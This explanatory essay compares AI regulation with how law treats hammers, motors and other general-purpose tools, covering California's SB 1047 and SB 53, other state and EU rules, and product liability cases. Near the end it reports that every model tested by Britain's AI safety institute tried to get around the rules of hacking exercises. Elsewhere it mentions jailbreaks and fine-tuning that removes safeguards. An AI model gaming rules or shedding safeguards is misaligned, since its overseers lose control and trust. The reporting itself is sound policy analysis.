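# How general-purpose and dual-use technologies have been regulated, and what this shows about regulating AI models or their uses

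## Upstream and downstream regulation, and the AI dispute over them

Governments can regulate a technology at several points between its manufacture and its use. Upstream regulation places duties on those who make or supply the technology, before anyone puts it to a particular use. Downstream regulation places duties on those who build it into a product, deploy it or use it. Most technologies are subject to both, but the balance differs greatly between, for example, medicines and hand tools.

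The choice between upstream and downstream regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) became a political fight in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated the companies training the largest AI models. Many opponents wanted the law to target harmful uses rather than the models themselves. They compared models to hammers and electric motors, and supporters responded with their own precedents.

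### From maker to user

A chemical company, for example, produces hydrogen peroxide in bulk. A cosmetics firm, the integrator, mixes it into hair bleach, a shop sells the bleach, and a hairdresser applies it to a customer's hair. Paper mills and hospitals buy the same chemical for other purposes, and in concentrated form it can be used in a homemade bomb.

Law can act at every step. It can require the chemical company to register the substance and report its dangers, cap the concentration in the bleach, or make dealers ask who is buying the strong solution and why. It can require a licence to keep that solution at home, or make exporters find out what a foreign customer wants it for. Or it can regulate none of these people and only prosecute the bomber. Each step at which a law acts is a point of control, and a country can use several at once.

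In the bleach, peroxide is a component, meaning something one firm supplies for use in another firm's product. The bleach has an intended use, which its maker declares and a regulator or court judges it against. Bulk peroxide hardly has one, because it is a general-purpose technology, with many unrelated uses that its maker does not choose. It is also dual-use, with both legitimate civilian uses and military or seriously harmful ones. A technology can be dual-use without being general-purpose. One example is a centrifuge for enriching uranium, since enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb.

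Hazard is the harm a thing could do, while risk also takes into account how likely and how large the harm is in actual use. A drum of strong peroxide is equally hazardous in a locked warehouse and in a flat, but it is much less risky in the warehouse. Upstream regulators mostly have to go by hazard because the use hasn't happened yet, whereas downstream regulators can look at the use itself, though sometimes only after it has done damage.

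The AI supply chain starts with the operator of a computing cluster, who rents machines to a developer. The developer uses them to train a model by adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Another firm may fine-tune the model, adjusting the weights further with additional data, or build it into a product such as a tool for searching case law. A law office deploys the tool, and a clerk types in questions. How much control the developer still has at that point depends on how the model was released. A hosted model runs on its provider's or a partner's servers, so the provider can monitor and withdraw access. Anyone can download, copy and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

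### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses of the California Legislature in late August 2024. The final text defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A firm that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, counted as a developer in its own right. The original developer also had to consider "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

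The bill dealt only with catastrophe. Its "critical harms" were:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a crime if a human did it;
- other harms of comparable gravity.

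Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests well enough for outsiders to replicate them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

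Reasonable care is the familiar standard of negligence law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of an early version of the bill, points out that California already holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The bill listed four factors for courts to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

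The attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could seek damages and injunctions as well as penalties. Where a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30% for a later violation. For a model at the threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. One clause voided any contract term that shifted this liability to a customer in exchange for access, so a developer could not have used its terms of service to move its responsibility downstream.

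The shutdown duty was narrower than commonly believed. It covered only the training run and copies under the developer's control, so it did not apply to open-weight copies on other people's computers.

Operators of large computing clusters also had duties. A cluster counted if it had fast enough networking and a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. It also had to keep records for seven years and be able to cut off the customer's access.

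### Why count operations

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies to a model. Computation serves as a proxy for capability, which is hard to measure and unknown before training. A July 2025 draft of SB 53, the law that followed SB 1047, shows why this proxy is attractive. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), under the draft, the attorney general would have had to consider three criteria when redefining which developers the law covers: whether a developer could know before training whether the law would cover it, how simple this was to determine, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. A count of operations meets all three criteria much better than a judgement about danger does.

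The $100 million floor on training cost matches the 10^26-operation threshold only when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. Once computing gets cheaper than that, a model can pass 10^26 operations and still fall outside the law because its training cost too little, although it is no less capable. SB 1047 let a state agency revise the operation counts from 2027 but left the dollar figure fixed, apart from inflation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) presented the dollar figure as a reassurance to startups. It makes sense for that purpose, but it would have become a worse measure of hazard as computing got cheaper.

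### How the bill changed, and why Newsom vetoed it

The March 2024 version was worded more strictly. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility of a "hazardous capability", including one that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. To qualify for the exemption, it had to certify under penalty of perjury that it could. Other developers could still train their models under safeguards, but the exemption still required a company to vouch for what outsiders might do with a model it had not yet trained.

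| | March 2024 | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | Same as June |
| Fine-tuned models | No separate threshold | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million |
| Core standard | Exclude hazardous capability, or adopt safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
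| Compliance filings go to | New Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney general |
| Outside audit | As appropriate | Accredited auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 | Annual audit, from 2026 |

Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* attributes several of the August changes to recommendations from the AI company Anthropic, and reports that the perjury clause was removed at the same stage. "Watered down" is a fair description of most changes in the table. The audit requirement is a mixed case, since it would start two years earlier but developers would no longer have to complete an audit before release. The industry stayed divided, with Google, Meta and OpenAI opposing the bill and Anthropic and Elon Musk giving it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

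Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill regulated models by the cost and size of their training rather than by their actual risks. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic functions "so long as a large system deploys it". Newsom wanted more empirical evidence about where the technology was heading, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

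These objections support different conclusions, and Senator Wiener's office complained that Newsom had criticised the bill in his message both for doing too little and for doing too much. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to change which models the upstream rules cover, perhaps to include more of them. Only the objection about deployment supports regulating downstream, and it applies rather poorly to the harms the bill listed. A model that can give precise instructions for attacking a power grid can do so even if its customers mostly use it to summarise emails. The bill also put no duties on those customers. Still, Newsom had a point about the burden on developers, who would have had to meet all the bill's duties even for a model they offered only for harmless work.

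### Model-level duties in December 2026

California's replacement for SB 1047, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the model-cost threshold with one based on company size, so the main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. According to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill sets no particular standards for these documents and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 drops SB 1047's ban on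 releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends letting companies design their own precautions while the state checks their claims, as a way of producing evidence for later laws. The approach has gaps. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake.

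New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same thresholds as California's SB 53 but requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration for large developers opened on November 10, and the state attorney general announced an enforcement unit a week later, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

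Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modeled on the other two (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It adds annual independent audits (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. California may already be moving beyond mandatory transparency, as its attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill to slow AI development (CBS News, 2026, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

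The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further than the American state laws. A provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give the firms that build on it the information they need, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. On the Act's original timetable, these duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began a year later.

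At the federal level in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which the law firm Arnold & Porter described in November, is not legally binding. Six companies have promised under the accord to set up internal safety teams and engage outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported on December 3.

### What a precedent can prove

Someone who cites an older technology in this dispute may be making a claim about workability or about consistency, and the two need different support.

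A precedent can help answer the objection that a type of regulation is impossible. If critics say that the operator of a computing cluster could never check its customers, it helps to point to chemical dealers who check theirs. But the dealers' checks work only if a dealer can recognise a suspicious order and a buyer refused by one dealer can't easily buy elsewhere. The precedent applies to computing clusters only to the extent that the same conditions hold there. It also has to include evidence of results, since a rule may be in force for decades without anyone knowing whether it prevents anything.

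One argument is that the law should treat like cases alike, so if it does not hold motor manufacturers responsible for what buyers do with the motors, it should not hold model developers responsible for what others do with the models. Motors and models are both components with countless uses, but that similarity supports the argument only if it is relevant to the reason for the rule. If the law spares motor manufacturers because they cannot foresee the finished machine, lose control of the motor at the sale, and can rely on the integrator to fit a guard, the argument depends on whether the same is true of model developers, and the answer may differ between hosted and open-weight models. If the reason is instead that a single motor can do only so much damage, control hardly matters and the size of the possible harm decides the case.

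Legislatures and courts do not always state their reasons, and when they do, they often give several. So two people can agree on every detail of an old regime and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Sweeping claims are easier to test. A single counterexample refutes the claim that the law never regulates a general-purpose technology before someone uses it. An old rule may also have been a mistake from the start, or the result of a well-organised industry's influence, in which case consistency is a poor reason to repeat it.

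## The hammer and electric-motor arguments against SB 1047

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, argued against SB 1047 by comparing AI models to electric motors. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, an open letter he wrote after the California Senate's vote in May 2024, Ng distinguished technologies, which people can apply in many ways, from applications, which meet the needs of particular customers. A motor is a technology that becomes an application when it is built into a blender, an electric vehicle, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng predicted that if a law made manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor harmfully, they would close or make motors too small for most purposes, and society would lose blenders and dialysis machines along with guided bombs. He thought regulators should assess applications instead, and perhaps ban some classes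 of them, such as certain munitions.

A business coalition made a similar argument about engines in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert*, a letter urging legislators to vote no, compared the bill to an imaginary law for engines "of a certain horsepower", presumably a reference to the bill's compute threshold. Engine makers would have to guarantee that nobody could use or misuse the engine to build an unreasonably dangerous product. They would be "automatically liable" for any harm, even if the engine had no defect and they had no role in developing the product.

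The hammer argument comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had publicly condemned the bill. Four months after the veto, Perault (2025) wrote for the firm in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, but "lawmakers don't create a separate legal regime to dictate how hammers are made". He said the same of computers and of the protocols that carry web pages and email. Congress put no duties on the protocols' developers, but anyone who used the protocols to break the law was legally responsible.

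SB 1047 contained both liability, a duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and rules about how a technology is made, which bind the maker before anyone is hurt. Ng and the coalition mainly objected to liability, while Perault objected to such rules.

### The argument in steps

The three texts share most of an argument, though none of them sets it out in full:

1. The maker of a general-purpose tool cannot foresee or prevent its misuse.
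2. The tool's good uses far outnumber its bad ones.
3. Making the maker liable for misuse would destroy the good uses.
4. The law therefore leaves the makers of other tools alone and pursues the people who misuse them.
5. AI models are like those tools, so the law should treat their makers in the same way.

The first three premises are about AI, and someone could accept them and oppose SB 1047 without comparing AI to motors. The last two appeal to consistency, and they depend on what the law requires of toolmakers.

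### Foresight, benefits and costs

Ng argued that developers cannot prevent misuse, and there is good evidence that they cannot prevent all of it. Nobody knows how to make a model that people can't adapt to harmful ends. Further training can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and users of hosted models keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. But safeguards can still prevent some misuse, just as car locks prevent some thefts.

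Whether a maker can foresee misuse depends on how specific the prediction has to be. A motor manufacturer doesn't know which of its motors will end up in a bomb, and a model developer can't identify which of its users will commit crimes. SB 1047 required developers to test for a few listed kinds of catastrophe, not to predict which users would cause one.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, described a hypothetical case on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024. In his example, Meta tests a future version of Llama, its open-weight model, and finds that it can easily attack critical infrastructure through undiscovered software flaws. Meta adds a guardrail that makes the model refuse such requests, then releases the weights. Someone spends a small sum to remove the guardrail and causes a catastrophe. Calvin called such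 a modification "very foreseeable", and Ng's own evidence that safeguards are fragile makes it more foreseeable. The first premise is much more convincing for a model that careful testing had found harmless.

The second premise rests on the number of good and bad uses, when it should rest on how much good and harm they do. Suppose a million customers each gain $100 from a model and one customer does $500 million of damage with it, the amount in SB 1047's definition of critical harm. The good uses outnumber the bad by a million to one, yet the damage exceeds the benefits by $400 million. The number of uses is a decent guide for motors, because a single motor can do only so much harm. It is a worse guide for any technology with rare but enormous harms, which are the only harms SB 1047 addressed. A precaution also need not sacrifice all the good uses. Testing whether a model will help build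 a chemical weapon takes the developer time and money, but it doesn't stop a customer from using the model to summarise emails.

The third premise is in some tension with the second. If motors do vastly more good than harm, their makers could pay for all the harm, raise prices to cover it, and still find plenty of buyers. Liability drives a useful product off the market when the maker can't collect enough of the benefit to pay for the harm, or can't estimate the harm well enough to insure against it. A developer that gives its model weights away can't raise its price to cover the harm, and an insurer would struggle to price a risk of mass casualties that has no claims history. So the third premise is most plausible for open-weight models.

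Calvin partly conceded this. He thought people could object in good faith that the bill would make large companies more reluctant to release the models on which startups build. He estimated that testing and compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, or less than $10 million for a $100 million model. Calvin supported the bill, and he had consulted people familiar with the work. His estimate does not include the cost of a release cancelled by a cautious legal department.

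### The liability in the analogies and in the bill

How much the bill would discourage developers also depends on how much liability it created, which the analogies exaggerate. Ng wrote that SB 1047 "may" make developers "potentially liable" for what others did with their models, but under his imaginary motor law the manufacturer is liable whenever anyone does harm with a motor. He was writing about an earlier, stricter version of the bill and had reason to say that ruling out a "hazardous capability" was practically impossible, but developers had to do so only to qualify for an exemption.

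The coalition has less of an excuse, because by late August the standard was reasonable care. The California Chamber of Commerce knew this, since it complained in the same letter that "reasonable care" is vague when the risks are speculative. A developer that had taken reasonable care would not have been "automatically liable" for anything. To win damages, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties.

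The letter also contains better objections than the engine argument. One is that the original developer remained responsible for fine-tuned versions of its model when the fine-tuning cost less than the bill's threshold. If someone cheaply retrained a model on data about biological weapons, the original developer might have had to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent such retraining.

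The coalition also asked whether it could ever be reasonable to release a model if a third party might still use it to cause a critical harm. The bill evidently allowed this, because it prohibited only "unreasonable" risks, but it didn't specify what chance of mass death would be reasonable. Courts can judge an engine maker's precautions against long experience with engines. Nobody has comparable experience with AI-assisted weapons, so developers could fairly worry about how a court would apply the standard.

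Perault wrote after SB 1047 had failed. The hammer passage is more relevant to the bill's requirements for tests, audits and limits on release than to liability. Those requirements would have applied even if no model ever hurt anyone, so a precedent about who pays for an accident can't show whether they were justified.

### The replies from Wiener and Calvin

In a July 2024 interview with Vox's Kelsey Piper, Senator Wiener responded to critics who had told him that the bill was like making engine makers liable for car accidents. "And they are", he replied. He said that someone injured in a crash can sue the engine maker if the engine's design contributed to it, but must prove negligence. He argued that AI developers were already in the same position, because anyone harmed by a model could sue its developer over any kind of harm under tort law, the civil law that lets injured people claim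 compensation. SB 1047 let only the attorney general sue and covered only catastrophes. Wiener said that he had also rejected strict liability, under which a maker pays even if it was careful.

On 80,000 Hours, Calvin extended the example to misuse. When an engine explodes because the driver misused the car, he said, the maker can still be liable if a reasonable, safer design was available. He thought many people in the AI industry wrongly believed that tort law did not apply to them. Some relied on the disclaimers in open-source licences, but a disclaimer binds only the person who accepts the licence, not a stranger whom the model harms. Others seemed to generalise from Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post.

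Both men were right that engine makers can be sued. But each of their examples involves a faulty engine, whereas the coalition's engine "was not defective" and Ng's motor works well in the bomb. Their replies therefore don't address the case the opponents cared about. The growth of the AI industry under ordinary tort law also doesn't show that SB 1047 would have been harmless. If Calvin was right that many developers thought tort law did not apply to them, that law can hardly have influenced their decisions.

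### Hammers in court

In *Dunham v. Vaughan & Bushnell* (1969), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a $50,000 verdict against the manufacturer of a claw hammer and a wholesaler that had never opened the box. Benjamin Dunham, who farmed and did machine work in Illinois, was under his tractor, tapping a steel pin into place, when a chip flew off the hammer's edge and blinded his right eye. He had used the hammer for about eleven months. Neither side's metallurgist found a flaw in the forging or the manufacture. They disagreed about whether softer steel would have been safer, but agreed that hammering gradually makes the metal more likely to chip.

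The judges looked for what the definitions of "defect" had in common. They concluded that a product is defective if it is dangerous because it fails to perform as people can reasonably expect, given its nature and intended function. A new hammer should not chip but a very old one might, and the judges left the cases in between to the jury. This was strict liability, so Dunham did not have to prove that the manufacturer had been careless. Wiener therefore understated his own point when he said that the victim of a bad engine would have to prove negligence.

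A tool's many uses do not protect its manufacturer from liability either. *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, a 1963 case reprinted in CALI's *Strict Products Liability*, involved a home workshop machine that worked as a saw, a drill and a lathe. A piece of wood flew out of the machine and struck its owner on the forehead, and the California Supreme Court held the manufacturer strictly liable.

Perault's sentence about hammers is true if he meant only that no statute deals with hammers alone, although the Dunham judgment mentions federal purchasing specifications that set a hardness range and required chipping tests. But the law does apply to how manufacturers make hammers. Dunham and the owner of the workshop machine were both using their tools normally, however, so neither decision would help someone attacked with a sound hammer. Courts ordinarily hold the attacker responsible for that,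 as Ng and Perault assumed.

### One motor maker, four cases

Motors raise a further complication because they reach the public inside other companies' products. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate instructions or warnings, and has special rules for component makers. In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted the main rule for component makers, section 5, after finding that every court to consider the doctrine had accepted it. Four sales by one motor maker illustrate the rule.

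In the first case, the blender's motor has bad insulation and gives a cook an electric shock. The motor maker is liable because the component is "defective in itself" and the defect caused the harm, even though the same motor could have gone into a fan.

In the second, the motor is sound, but the blender company has left out the switch that should stop the blades when someone lifts off the jug, and the cook loses a finger. The blender company is liable, and the motor maker is not.

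The Tennessee case was much like this. McArthur Davis worked at a factory that made microwave ovens, on a line of metal presses made by Komatsu. Each press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line when anything broke it. Another company had designed the layout and put an unloading robot in the path of one press's beam, so the factory had to turn that light curtain off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and Davis lost three fingers and half his thumb. Komatsu argued that it had supplied a sound press for a line that others had designed, and the federal trial court had agreed.

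An engine maker has won on the same ground. After Hurricane Ike in 2008, three people in Houston died of carbon monoxide poisoning from a portable generator running in a closed garage. Their families sued Fuji Heavy Industries, which had built the engine, arguing that the engine should have had an automatic shutoff. The Fifth Circuit rejected the claim without a trial in *Smith v. Robin America, Inc.* (2012), an unpublished decision with little force as precedent. The judges saw no evidence that a shutoff was feasible when Fuji built the engine in 2005, and thought it would logically be part of the generator rather than the engine. So engine makers can be sued, as Wiener said, but this one won because its engine was not defective.

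In the third sale, the blender company invites the motor maker to help redesign the blender, and the motor maker chooses a drive that keeps the blades turning after the jug comes off. The motor maker is liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the motor into the design, the integration made the blender defective, and that defect injured the cook. Building a motor to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice is not enough by itself.

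The Texas Court of Appeals' decision in *Toshiba International Corporation v. Henry* shows that a supplier can help a customer use its product without becoming responsible for the machine the customer builds. Toshiba made an electronic controller for industrial motors, suitable for anything from a fan to a rock crusher. The aluminium company Alcoa wired one into a machine for winding scrap. The machine started at full speed when a worker had selected the slow setting, and a jury awarded him and his wife $430,610. The appeals court held that Toshiba owed them no duty, even though it had supplied a 46-page manual with wiring diagrams and a telephone number for questions.

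In the fourth sale, the buyer tells the motor maker's sales staff that the motor is for a bomb to use against a crowd, and they sell it anyway. Section 5 gives the victims no claim, because the motor is not defective and its maker had no part in designing the bomb. The victims would rely instead on negligent entrustment. Under that rule, suppliers can be liable for harm if they know, or have reason to know, that the person they are supplying is likely to use the thing dangerously. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk driver, and courts have differed over how far the rule extends to outright sales. Liability depends on what the supplier knew about the particular buyer. Knowing that some unidentified customer will probably do harm one day is not usually enough.

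Actual court decisions are less clear-cut than these examples. David Fischer (2002), a law professor at the University of Missouri, wrote that the cases on component suppliers "often appear confused and contradictory" on the surface.

### Comparing the rules

The fourth premise is therefore true only of tools and components that are not defective, and only when the maker neither helped design the dangerous product nor knew what the buyer was planning. The table compares the real rules with the imaginary ones and with SB 1047.

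| | Must the maker be at fault? | Must the product be defective? | Does it cover a stranger's deliberate misuse? | Who can sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The motor and engine laws imagined by Ng and the coalition | No | No | Yes | Not specified |
| American product liability | Often not | Yes | Rarely, if the product is sound | Anyone injured |
| SB 1047, final text | Yes | No | Yes, for critical harms | Attorney general |

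SB 1047 was more lenient on AI developers than the law is on hammer makers in one respect and stricter in another. A hammer maker can lose a case without being careless, which could not have happened to a developer under the bill. But someone injured by a hammer has to show that it was defective, while California would have had to show only that the developer had not taken reasonable care against a catastrophe. Wiener was thinking of the first difference when he called the bill light-touch, and his opponents were thinking of the second. Treating developers like hammer makers would have removed the duty that the opponents disliked but made developers strictly liable for defects.

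### Where a model developer fits

Courts have clearly explained the reasons for the component rule. According to the commentary to section 5, which the Tennessee Supreme Court quoted, liability would force a component seller to scrutinise a product it had no role in developing and second-guess a business "already charged with responsibility for the integrated product". The court also quoted a 1980 federal decision on specialised machine parts, in which the judges weighed the drawbacks of such checks, including "stifled innovation", against the benefit of giving victims another company to sue.

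That is essentially Ng's third premise, and it applies well to much of the AI business. If a legal software company builds a research tool on someone else's model and fails to check the tool's citations, the company is much better placed than the model's developer to notice the problem. Judging by the Toshiba case, the developer would not become responsible by providing documentation and a support line, though it might by helping to design the tool.

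The rule fits less well when the developer supplies the user directly. Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast June 23, 2016* (2016) reported that in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties*, the California Supreme Court refused to apply it to a supplier whose raw materials had allegedly injured a worker directly while he used them as the supplier intended. The materials had not become part of any other finished product. By the same logic, a chatbot that a developer offers to the public under its own name looks more like a finished blender than a motor.

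SB 1047 was mainly meant to address the person who tries to kill people with a capable model, and none of the four motor sales matches that case well. The developer does not know the buyer and has not helped with the plan. No responsible company has designed the final product, so the main reason for sparing component makers is missing. The law also spares the maker of a hammer used in a murder, even though no responsible company is involved there either. But in that case the state can punish the murderer, and one hammer can't do $500 million of damage.

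Victims could still argue that the model was defective. A model that gives a would-be poisoner a working recipe has not failed to perform the way Dunham's hammer did, so they would probably need Calvin's argument that a safer design was available. Texas law, which governed the generator case, defines such a design as one that was feasible at the time and would have reduced the risk without substantially impairing the product's usefulness. A court could compare the model with a rival's that refuses such requests. But Ng's evidence would now help the developer if the model is open-weight. If no known safeguard survives fine-tuning, victims may have no safer design to cite, unless a court accepts that the developer should have kept the model on its own servers.

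### The EU's new product liability rules

The American cases on hammers and motors leave open whether software is a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the question for the European Union. It replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into their own law. LexBlog's *EU member states begin rolling out new product liability rules* (2025) reported that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and that eight other countries had published bills.

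Liability under the directive does not depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and software counts as a product even when customers use it only through the cloud. Software developers, including providers of AI systems, count as manufacturers according to the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a directive's purpose. Information does not count as a product, so an author is not strictly liable for the contents of an e-book. The recitals don't settle whether a chatbot's dangerous answer counts as a software failure or as information.

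Under the directive, the cases of the faulty motor and the badly designed blender would be decided much as they are in America. A component maker is liable if its part is defective and makes the whole product defective, and the victim can recover the full amount from either the component maker or the product's manufacturer. The component maker is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in the manufacturer's design or instructions. The directive has no equivalent of the American rule on substantial participation, and it leaves the sale to a known bomber to other national laws.

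A motor maker loses control of a motor once it is sold, but European Union product liability law treats software as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. The manufacturer can be liable for defects that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. This describes a hosted model well. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and puts it back on the market also counts as a manufacturer, and this could include companies that fine-tune open-weight models. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

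Misuse by others is only a partial defence. The maker of a defective product is fully liable even when a third party contributed to the damage, such as a hacker who exploits a security flaw, an example given in the European Union's recitals. But the product must be defective. Courts must consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", which the recitals say includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. In explaining when courts should presume a defect, the recitals limit foreseeable use to lawful behaviour. A developer could therefore argue that its model is not defective merely because a terrorist found a use for it. A victim might reply that easily defeated safeguards are a security flaw like any other.

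The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the victim shows this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, so a victim would not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. But only individuals can be compensated, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, or loss of non-professional data. A power company could not use the directive to recover the cost of an attack on its grid, which is the kind of loss SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

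The European Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed with Jahangir (2026) the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that Parliament is divided over reviving the rules. A Green member argued for them by saying, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". But an exploding charger is a defective product, and manufacturers already have to pay for the damage those cause. Like Wiener's engine, the comparison doesn't show who should pay when a working model helps a criminal.

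## Features of AI models that decide whether a precedent applies

American courts exempt the maker of a non-defective motor from liability for the finished machine mainly because another company designs that machine and is better placed to make it safe. Whether that reasoning applies to AI depends on what developers can know about a model before release and what they can do about it afterwards.

### No single use, and abilities found late

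*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose models with older, task-specific ones. The developer of a tool for screening job applicants trains it for that task on past cases with known outcomes, and holds some cases back to check its predictions. This test has a clear target, and other people can repeat it. A language model learns by predicting missing words in vast amounts of text, without being trained for a particular job. The same model can then write children's stories, assess mortgage applications or debug code, and each use has its own dangers and often its own regulator. Wang and colleagues argue that test scores are a poor guide to how well the model will do any of these jobs, because the test questions seldom resemble the real work and much depends on how a customer prompts or fine-tunes the model.

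Motors have a mild version of the same problem. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), by three safety specialists at the University of York, describes their attempt to assess a flat electric motor for cars without knowing which car it would go into. A carmaker might put one at each wheel or use them only at the rear, and analysing every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. The problem was mild because the motor had only one purpose, which was to drive a car.

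Developers also learn what a model can do only by testing it after it is built. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from the leading companies. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models first completed expert-level hacking tasks that year, having managed only apprentice-level ones in 2023. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Bad behaviour can also go unnoticed until testing. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises with clear rules, and all five tried to get around them, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A law that requires developers to list a model's dangers at the design stage therefore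 requires information they don't yet have. A law that requires tests before release is more realistic, but its effectiveness is limited by the quality of the tests.

### Copies, changes and control

OpenAI (2026) said that in July 2026 it withdrew an experimental model by deactivating it, encrypting it and restricting its own researchers' access. It could do this because it held the weights. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it once others have downloaded it, so a rule such as an export control would have to apply before the weights are published. Open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in the data that AISI cited. If that gap holds, restricting access to the strongest hosted models delays the spread of a dangerous ability by less than a year.

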